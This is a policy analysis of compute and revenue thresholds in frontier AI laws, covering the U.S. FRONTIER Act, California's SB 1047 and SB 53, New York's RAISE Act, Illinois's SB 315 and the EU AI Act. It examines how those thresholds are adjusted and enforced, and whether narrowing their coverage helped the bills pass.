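Under the U.S. House text of the FRONTIER Act, the Under Secretary must review the thresholds at least every two years and publish a decision on whether to raise them, with reasons. Any increase must go through public notice and comment. It takes effect no sooner than 180 days after publication and changes only later obligations.

The official must set each threshold at the level that best covers developers whose work presents catastrophic risk and leaves out the others. The factors to consider include inflation, the cost of training, and efficiency gains in algorithms and hardware. This instruction conflicts with the rule that the official can only raise the compute threshold. If better methods let developers build a dangerous model with 5 × 10^25 operations, the official would need to lower the threshold to cover them.

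It is also unclear whether a later official could undo an increase. Agencies can usually repeal their own rules, so an official who repealed an increase to 10^27 could argue that the statutory figure of 10^26 applied again. A developer that the repeal brought back under the law would argue that the repeal lowered the threshold, which the bill does not authorise.

Raising the threshold would also widen the gap that the bill's preemption clause leaves. If the official raised the compute threshold to 10^27, a developer at 5 × 10^26 would lose its federal duties, and states could not impose new ones in their place.

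### California's yearly review

In September 2025, Wiener gave up a provision letting the Attorney General adjust SB 53's coverage by regulation, and a yearly review replaced it, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025). The California Department of Technology must advise the legislature every year on whether and how to update the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer. The first report is due by 1 January 2027.

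In *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), the law firm Orrick sees the review as a response to scope creep, since more developers will pass 10^26 operations as computing improves. It warns that the thresholds are not guaranteed to keep pace. The department could also recommend wider coverage, for instance if it found that models below 10^26 operations had become dangerous.

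Either kind of change would be slow. If the department recommended a new threshold on 1 January 2027 and the legislature adopted it in an ordinary bill that year, the threshold would take effect on 1 January 2028. The Attorney General could have acted without waiting for a bill.

The revenue threshold also falls in real terms if the legislature leaves it alone, because SB 53 does not adjust it for inflation. At 3 percent inflation, $500 million in ten years would be worth about $372 million in today's money, so the heavier tier would gradually reach smaller companies. SB 1047 avoided this by indexing its $100 million cost test to inflation.

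New York and Illinois wrote the same figures as California into their own statutes, so an amendment in California would not change theirs. Companies that value one definition across all three states therefore have a reason to resist any change, or to lobby for it in all three at once.

### Calls to raise the EU threshold

France asked for an update to the threshold before the upper-tier duties had started to apply. *EU threshold for AI models with 'systemic risk' needs reviewing, France urges* (Bertuzzi and Comte, 2025) reported on a government document of 20 January that called for a new threshold by 2 August 2025 and a pause in EU legislation. The two requests were compatible because the Commission can change the threshold without reopening the Act. France's economy ministry was trying to promote start-ups such as Mistral, whose largest models were already above 10^25 by Epoch AI's estimates.

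Others were more worried about the models that the threshold missed, and a higher threshold would miss even more. LexisNexis' *EU AI Act systemic-risk designations* (February 2025) discussed qualitative criteria as an alternative to compute.

In July 2025 the independent experts who led the drafting of the safety chapter of the EU's code of practice joined the calls for change. The code is a voluntary way to comply with the Act's duties on general-purpose models. In a statement accompanying the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they said they had written the chapter for about 5 to 15 companies. They thought the 10^25 threshold might have been appropriate when it applied to a handful of models, but cited estimates that it would cover hundreds within a few years.

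They offered the Commission four remedies:

- updating the threshold
- giving companies a fast and reliable way to contest the presumption
- exploring thresholds based on other factors, including capability
- announcing that it would enforce the duties only for risks specific to the most advanced models

The statement gave no new figure. A speaker in *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, said the chairs had publicly suggested 10^26.

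Their assumption about the number of companies still looked reasonable at the time. Epoch's mid-2025 estimates put models from at least ten developers above 10^25 FLOP, and some of those developers may not have offered them in the EU. The number of models was growing faster than the number of companies, which matters for the regulator's workload but less for a company that can use one safety framework for all its models.

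The experts and the governments wanted similar changes for different reasons. The experts wanted to keep the rules focused on the most advanced models. France and Germany wanted to ease the burden on local firms, according to *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025). A much smaller increase might have satisfied the two governments. By Epoch's estimates, a threshold of 3 × 10^25 would have removed both Mistral Large and Mistral Large 2 from the upper tier while keeping Meta's Llama 3.1 405B in it.

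Any increase would also have helped some of Mistral's foreign competitors. At 3 × 10^25, ByteDance's Doubao-pro and Huawei's Pangu Ultra would have fallen outside the presumption, and at 10^26, Llama 3.1 405B would have too. A compute threshold cannot favour European companies over others that train models with the same amount of compute.

### The Commission's delay

The Commission planned to brief member states on an update to the threshold at the European AI Board meeting on 18 September 2025. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU decision on pausing parts of AI Act pushed back* that the meeting had moved to 24 October. The Commission preferred to keep the threshold separate from its wider effort to simplify EU digital law, which became the Digital Omnibus.

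Germany nevertheless raised the subject in its October proposals for that package. It wanted criteria that went beyond computing power, according to heise's *Federal government wants to massively revise EU AI rules*. In September, the German industry federation BDI had asked for revised systemic-risk thresholds as part of a more user-friendly code of practice, in *Stellungnahme Gutachten SG2509290024*. The code could not have changed the threshold, because the Act sets it.

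An internal Commission note from early February 2026 listed the secondary legislation under the Act that the Commission wanted to complete that year. Procedures for enforcing the rules on general-purpose models, including fines, came first. The priorities also included a review of the compute threshold but not work on the systemic-risk criteria, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). The Commission therefore seemed more willing to reconsider the threshold, as France had asked, than to develop the broader criteria that Germany wanted. It was unclear whether the Commission might still take up the items it had set aside later in 2026.

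The update was on the priority list, but by 9 April the Commission still had not committed to it. Experts and governments had urged an update, and tens of models were expected to pass 10^25 in the coming months. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, called the issue an early test of whether the Act's implementation could keep up with the market.

The Omnibus negotiations help explain why the Commission wanted to handle the threshold separately. In the Council of the EU's *MS comments on the second Presidency compromise text* (2026), Finland warned that adding issues such as new prohibited practices would delay the package and make the rules less predictable, while Ireland asked for fixed deadlines. Neither comment concerned the compute threshold, but a dispute over the 10^25 figure could have caused the same delay. A delegated act avoided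 that risk, though it also meant the Omnibus deadline put no pressure on the Commission to decide.

Parliament approved the Omnibus on 16 June 2026 by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions (European Parliament, *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*). It entered into force on 27 July, according to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence* (2026) by AKOS, the Slovenian regulator. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) softened the duty to train staff in AI and extended some relief for small companies to somewhat larger ones, but left both the 10^25 figure and the Commission's power to amend it unchanged.

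### Enforcement with the old number

Enforcement began on 2 August 2026 with the threshold that negotiators had chosen in December 2023, but classification now had more serious consequences. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission can evaluate models, restrict their access to the EU market and fine a company merely for refusing to provide information.

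The Commission has few people to use these powers. The code's drafters wanted 100 staff in the AI Office's safety unit and 200 for implementing the whole Act. Days before enforcement began, the unit that evaluates models had 36 staff, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). If 300 models were above the threshold, each member of that unit would oversee about eight. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reported that by October the Commission faced criticism over the pace and resourcing of enforcement.

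As of early December 2026, the 10^25 threshold still applies, and the Commission appears not to have adopted a delegated act to change it. Even if it adopted one in January 2027, the normal period for objections would run until April.

### Certainty, adaptability and who gains

Developers want certainty because they commit chips and money to a training run long before it ends. If an agency lowered the threshold halfway through, a company could need a safety framework and staff it had not planned for. But advance notice solves most of this problem. The FRONTIER Act's minimum of 180 days is about twice the length of a three-month training run, and the same delay could apply to a decrease.

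A fixed threshold also gives companies less certainty than it appears to, because they know what next year's rule will be but not whether their next model will stay below the threshold. Companies catching up with the leaders lose most from a fixed compute threshold, since they take on upper-tier duties for models that are no longer exceptional. The leaders lose little, because any plausible threshold would cover them. Developers that get unusually good results from little compute benefit from a fixed threshold, and they would be the first to lose if it were lowered.

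Supporters of an adjustable threshold want officials to be able to correct mistakes, but changing one number cannot correct all of them. Suppose one company trains an unremarkable model with 2 × 10^26 operations and another trains a dangerous model with 4 × 10^25. A threshold of 10^26 covers only the unremarkable model. Raising the threshold to 3 × 10^26 would exempt both models, and lowering it to 3 × 10^25 would cover both. No threshold can cover only the dangerous model, because it was trained with fewer operations.

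The EU can deal with this case because the Commission could raise the threshold above Plover's model and designate Curlew's individually. Raising the threshold is therefore less risky in Europe than under the American laws, which don't allow individual designation. But each designation requires evidence and staff. With 36 evaluators, the Commission might exclude many models by raising the threshold and designate very few.

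The FRONTIER Act's official could release Plover from its duties but could not add Curlew. The democratic argument for this limit is that only Congress can decide to impose duties on more companies. The limit also protects start-ups from an agency that wants to expand its authority. SB 1047's fixed dollar amounts served the same purpose, though the agency still had some room to lower the compute threshold.

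The democratic argument for a raise-only power is weaker because raising a threshold removes duties that Congress chose to impose. That argument would support giving Congress control over both increases and decreases, as California's legislature has under SB 53. A raise-only power also encourages lobbying for higher thresholds. Every two years, companies just above a threshold could ask the official to raise it, while anyone worried about models below it would have to persuade Congress to pass a new law.

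## Whether narrower coverage helped bills pass

Companies also lobby for higher thresholds while a bill is pending, and sponsors often agree because they expect narrower coverage to reduce opposition. Four state bills offer some evidence on whether this works. By the time a governor acted on them, California's SB 1047 and SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 imposed their main duties only on a few large developers. Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047, and the other three became law.

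| Bill | Change in coverage | Change in duties | Final votes | Governor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 | Cost test added, then a cost floor for fine-tuners | Proposed regulator dropped and standard of care eased, but audits kept | Assembly 48–16, Senate 30–9 | Vetoed, September 2024 |
| SB 53 | Revenue test added, then raised to $500 million | Audits dropped, maximum fine cut from $10 million to $1 million | Senate 29–8 | Signed, September 2025 |
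| RAISE Act | Cost test replaced by revenue test | Ban on dangerous releases dropped, fines cut by 90 percent | Senate 58–1, before the changes | Signed, December 2025 |
| SB 315 | Same tests as California and New York | Yearly audits added | Senate 52–5, House 110–0 | Signed, July 2026 |

### Votes before and after narrowing

All four bills had comfortable majorities, whatever their coverage. The California Senate passed SB 1047 by 32 votes to 1 when it had no cost test, and by 30 to 9 after Wiener narrowed it. New York's Senate passed the RAISE Act almost unanimously with its original cost test and $10 million fines. The California Senate's *Senate Daily Summary* (2025) records a 29–8 vote for SB 53, down from 37–0, but the earlier vote was on a version about whistleblowers and public computing that did not yet have disclosure duties.

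Opposition in California therefore grew as coverage shrank. The narrowing probably didn't cause this, since SB 1047 became far more controversial over the summer and SB 53 gained most of its content between the two votes. But sponsors evidently didn't need narrower coverage to win a majority, so if it helped the bills become law, it did so by making the governors more likely to sign.

Newsom's two decisions fit poorly with the theory that narrower coverage helps bills pass. SB 1047 would have given no duties to a developer that trained a model above 10^26 operations for $90 million, while SB 53 gives that developer some duties whatever its revenue. In that respect, the law Newsom signed covers more companies than the bill he vetoed. But it requires much less of them, with no audits, no shutdown requirement and no ban on releasing an unreasonably dangerous model.

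### Who changed position on SB 1047

The California Chamber of Commerce led a coalition of trade associations that opposed SB 1047 from start to finish. In March 2024, CalChamber (2024) told senators that the federal government was already dealing with the issue. By late August, Wiener had added the $100 million cost test and the $10 million floor for fine-tuners, but CalChamber's *Floor Alert* (2024) still urged a no vote because "no amount of fine-tuning or clarification" could fix the bill. CalChamber acknowledged that the latest amendments addressed a few concerns, such as the penalty of perjury, but it denied that the bill would affect only large developers, because startups might lose the chance to build on the newest models.

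CalChamber also used the cost test to argue against the bill, complaining that it would leave cheaper and more efficient models unchecked even if they could cause critical harm. Newsom made a similar point in his veto message a month later. Opponents could not have made this argument against a bill that covered every dangerous model.

Startup investors disputed that the cost test spared startups. On 2 August a16z wrote to Wiener that the $100 million threshold was "largely meaningless", since several companies it had funded had each raised more than that to train models. But the bill counted the computing cost of a single model, which can be much less than a company has raised. The firm also claimed that anyone who modified a covered model in any way would be subject to the law. Under the bill's text at the time, a company that modified a covered model became a developer only if it used at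 least 3 × 10^25 operations to fine-tune it. a16z cited three existing models above 3 × 10^25 as evidence that coverage would spread, but their developers had trained all three from scratch, so the fine-tuning threshold did not apply to them.

Two weeks later Wiener added the cost floor for fine-tuners, which addressed part of a16z's complaint. a16z, Google and Meta still opposed the bill, according to TechRepublic's *Controversial California AI Law Moves Forward with Amendments from Anthropic*.

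Google, Meta and OpenAI had little to gain from a cost test, because each could easily spend $100 million on a training run. They objected to the bill on other grounds. A Meta executive complained of "unrealistic obligations on open source providers", according to the Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI*. Google said the bill would make California one of the world's least favourable places to develop AI, Local News Matters reported. OpenAI (2024) wrote to Wiener on 21 August, after both changes in coverage, that the federal government should regulate frontier models because they affect national security and competition with China, while states could deal with issues such as deepfakes and bias in hiring. No threshold could have met this objection without exempting OpenAI. Wiener replied that the company had not criticised any provision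 of the bill, according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024).

Newsom also heard from senior members of his own party. On 19 August, House Science Committee Democrats (2024) acknowledged that the latest amendments had improved the bill but still saw "substantial problems with the underlying construct". Members of California's congressional delegation, including Nancy Pelosi, had already encouraged Newsom to veto it.

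Anthropic was the main developer to change position. It had offered to support the bill if Wiener amended it, and on 21 August Anthropic (2024) told Newsom that the benefits now "likely outweigh" the costs, though it was not certain. The company noted that the bill would largely exempt smaller players, but the $100 million test can't explain the change because it was already in the bill when Anthropic made its original offer. Anthropic had mainly objected to a new state division that would issue prescriptive guidance and to penalties before any harm had occurred. The August text removed the division and limited those penalties.

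Anthropic wrote that the bill had attracted so much opposition partly because its proponents had underrated the need to avoid collateral damage "until very late in the process". By that account, narrow coverage and light duties might have reduced opposition more if the bill had started with them.

Safety advocates kept supporting SB 1047 as its coverage narrowed. Two months after the cost test was added, *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell* (2024) called the bill "the bare minimum for effective regulation". Elon Musk also supported it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *AI safety bill passes California Legislature* (2024), although it would probably have covered xAI. Consumer Watchdog's *CA AI Bills Get Watered Down As They Move to Senate Floor* criticized the August amendments, but for weakening duties and liability in general.

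### SB 53 lost opponents before it gained a revenue test

SB 53 allows a better comparison, because Wiener lightened the duties before he narrowed the coverage. The table counts the organisations that registered opposition, as listed in the Assembly privacy committee's analyses of SB 1047 (Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, 2024) and of SB 53 in July (Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, 2025) and September (Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, 2025).

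| Hearing | Coverage at the time | Opposed | Opposed unless amended |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, June 2024 | Over 10^26 operations and over $100 million | 19 | 2 |
| SB 53, July 2025 | Over 10^26 operations | 2 | 4 |
| SB 53, September 2025 | Over 10^26 operations, with heavier duties above $500 million in revenue | 5 | 4 |

The opponents of SB 1047 included the National Federation of Independent Business, the California Land Title Association and the Flasher Barricade Association, a trade group for traffic-safety companies, although these groups' members were not going to train a $100 million model. None of the three registered opposition to SB 53 in July 2025, when it had no financial threshold. But SB 53 also replaced most of SB 1047's safety mandates with disclosure.

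These numbers suggest that lighter duties removed more opponents than narrower coverage did. They are rough evidence, because the July text was only eight days old at the hearing and the committee warned in September that some groups might not have updated their positions. The count also gives a small trade group the same weight as CalChamber.

CalChamber had softened from opposition to "oppose unless amended" by July, before the revenue test was added. That month it warned Wiener not to fall back on a cost test like SB 1047's. It also objected to letting the Attorney General redefine who was covered and to counting contractors as employees in the whistleblower rules. Wiener removed the Attorney General's power and took contractors out of the whistleblower protections. CalChamber thanked him for "meaningful improvements" but still held the same position in September, so neither the changes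 to coverage nor the change to the whistleblower rules fully won it over.

The committee listed 13 changes that Wiener had made by September to address opponents' concerns. Only about four affected which developers or models the bill covered, or who could change that coverage. Most of the others made the duties lighter or clearer. Besides dropping audits and cutting the maximum fine, Wiener narrowed the kinds of incident that developers must report, protected statements made in good faith and kept assessments of internal use confidential. Another change stopped cities and counties from passing their own rules on frontier models. Because Wiener made so many changes, it is impossible to tell how much the higher revenue threshold contributed to what followed.

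Anthropic joined the list of supporters between July and September. Its letter praised the exemption for smaller companies and the use of disclosure instead of the previous year's "prescriptive technical mandates". The sponsors lost no registered supporters by narrowing coverage, since every organisation listed in July was still listed in September, when unions and parents' groups had also joined.

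OpenAI and Meta remained among the largest and most vocal opponents of SB 53, according to Government Technology's *Newsom Signs Hot-Button AI Frontier Bill*. OpenAI warned Newsom about duplicating federal and international rules. Collin McCune of a16z said the bill's biggest danger was the precedent it set for states to regulate AI, which could leave startups facing 50 different regimes. Almost no startup has duties under SB 53, but McCune could still cite the burden on startups because the argument was now about laws other states might pass.

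### Hochul's changes came after the vote

In New York, narrower coverage may have helped win Governor Hochul's signature, but it could not have helped the bill through the legislature, which had passed it six months earlier. The sponsors had little room to refuse her terms because the bill would have died if she had not acted by the end of the year, as Andrews explains in *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*.

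OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the law after the rewrite. The revenue test exempted neither company, since both had revenue far above $500 million by then, but they benefited from lighter duties, lower fines and a law that closely matched California's. Chris Lehane of OpenAI said the company still preferred a federal standard but welcomed the combination of the two states. The revenue threshold was part of the California text that Hochul wanted to copy, and nothing in these statements suggests that it mattered to either company by itself.

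Andrews attributes the changes to pressure from the technology industry. One source of that pressure was Leading the Future, a super PAC (a political fund that can raise and spend unlimited sums) whose backers include a16z. In November 2025 it said it would campaign against Assembly Member Bores, who was running for Congress. It called the earlier version of the RAISE Act an example of "patchwork, uninformed, and bureaucratic state laws". This objection was to states regulating AI at all, so a higher threshold would not have addressed it.

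### Illinois passed heavier duties with the same coverage

Illinois provides the best evidence that narrow coverage can help. Legislators kept the thresholds that California and New York had used and added the yearly audits that sponsors in both states had given up. Dougherty reports that only five senators, all Republicans, voted against SB 315, and that OpenAI and Anthropic supported it. TechNet objected to the audits, but legislators kept them.

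Legislators could add yearly audits without giving most AI companies a direct reason to fight the bill, because the audits applied only to large frontier developers. Universities and small developers would have had good reason to object if the audits had covered everyone who trains a general-purpose model. On this view, sponsors can narrow a bill's coverage to get stronger duties for the companies it still covers.

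But other factors made the audits easier to accept. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* notes that the audits do not begin until 2028, which gives companies and auditors about a year and a half to prepare. Large developers also already had to publish safety frameworks in California, so much of what an Illinois auditor would check already existed.

OpenAI's change of position is especially hard to explain by coverage or duties. The company opposed SB 53, which did not require audits, and supported SB 315, which did. Both laws put it in the heavier tier. By the time it supported SB 315, California's law was in force and New York had agreed to a similar one. MultiState reports that OpenAI now endorsed matching state laws as a route to a national standard, which it called "reverse federalism". Consistent rules across states seem to have mattered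 more to OpenAI than narrow coverage.

### Other explanations

Newsom had a political reason to sign SB 53 that he did not have with SB 1047. After vetoing SB 1047, he commissioned the California Report, and Wiener presented SB 53 as a way to carry out its recommendations. Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist whom CalMatters (2024) had listed among SB 1047's opponents, helped lead the group behind the report. It would have been awkward for Newsom to reject a bill based on advice he had requested, especially advice that a prominent critic of SB 1047 had helped write.

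The report is better evidence that duties mattered than that coverage did. Wiener followed its advice on transparency and incident reporting, but not its warning about thresholds based on company size. He also dropped the audits, although the group had stressed the value of outside assessment.

Federal policy had changed too. In August 2024 CalChamber told legislators that "the federal government IS acting", citing guidance that federal officials were drafting under President Biden's executive order. Newsom wrote in his veto message that a California-only approach might be justified if Congress did nothing. President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, and Hochul and Pritzker both said when signing their bills that the federal government had failed to act.

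By the time Hochul signed the RAISE Act, the White House had threatened states with lawsuits and the loss of broadband funding over their AI laws. These threats might have discouraged governors from signing, but they also gave states a reason to adopt similar rules, since opponents could then complain less about a patchwork of state laws. Companies that wanted a single national standard could also treat the state laws as a model. These pressures would favour a shared threshold whether it covered few developers or many.

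The effect of campaign spending is harder to assess. Technology companies and investors put millions of dollars into super PACs during the fight over SB 53, and Leading the Future targeted Bores before Hochul signed the RAISE Act. The threat of such spending may have made governors want milder bills, but it did not stop any of the three bills or keep Illinois legislators from adding a duty that the industry disliked.

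Concern about AI risk had also grown by 2026. Daniel Didech, who sponsored SB 315 in the Illinois House, said there had already been an AI-inspired mass shooting and an AI-assisted attack on a municipal water utility. He also cited Anthropic's Mythos model, which the company had considered too dangerous to release to the public because of its hacking ability. In 2024, supporters of SB 1047 had mostly warned about models that did not yet exist. More concrete dangers would have made a stronger bill easier to pass at any threshold, though Didech's remarks are one sponsor's argument and don't establish why other members voted for SB 315.

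### What sponsors gained by giving up coverage

Narrow coverage may still have been necessary, even though it was not enough to save SB 1047. In July 2025 the Assembly committee quoted a letter from opponents complaining that SB 53's protocols would be a heavy burden on startups. The revenue test addressed that complaint, which could make it easier for a legislator worried about local startups to vote for the bill. By September the committee was quoting a letter from CalChamber and its allies with the opposite complaint, that small developers of dangerous models would escape the heavier duties. Trade groups that stayed out of the fight don't appear in the lists of opponents, so those lists may understate what narrowing achieved.

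A threshold changes the interests only of companies near it, and few of the important opponents were near one. OpenAI, Google and Meta could expect to exceed any threshold under discussion with a large enough training run, while small businesses and most startups would have been exempt under all of them. As far as outsiders can tell, raising SB 53's revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million did not move any existing frontier developer out of the tier with heavier obligations when the law took effect, so it gave no known developer a direct reason to drop its opposition. The change also gave up little coverage at first, but the loss will matter more if a well-funded laboratory with modest sales trains a dangerous model.

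All four bills had narrow coverage when a governor decided on them, so they can't show what would have happened to a broader bill or settle which account is right. They do show that narrow coverage isn't enough to get a bill signed, and that legislators can add a demanding duty without widening coverage. The four cases also aren't independent, because Newsom decided two of them, all three governors are Democrats, and New York and Illinois copied much of California's text.

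A cleaner test would be a bill with SB 53's disclosure duties and no revenue threshold. The 8 July 2025 text of SB 53 was such a bill, but Wiener agreed to add a revenue threshold eight days later, before either chamber had voted on that text.
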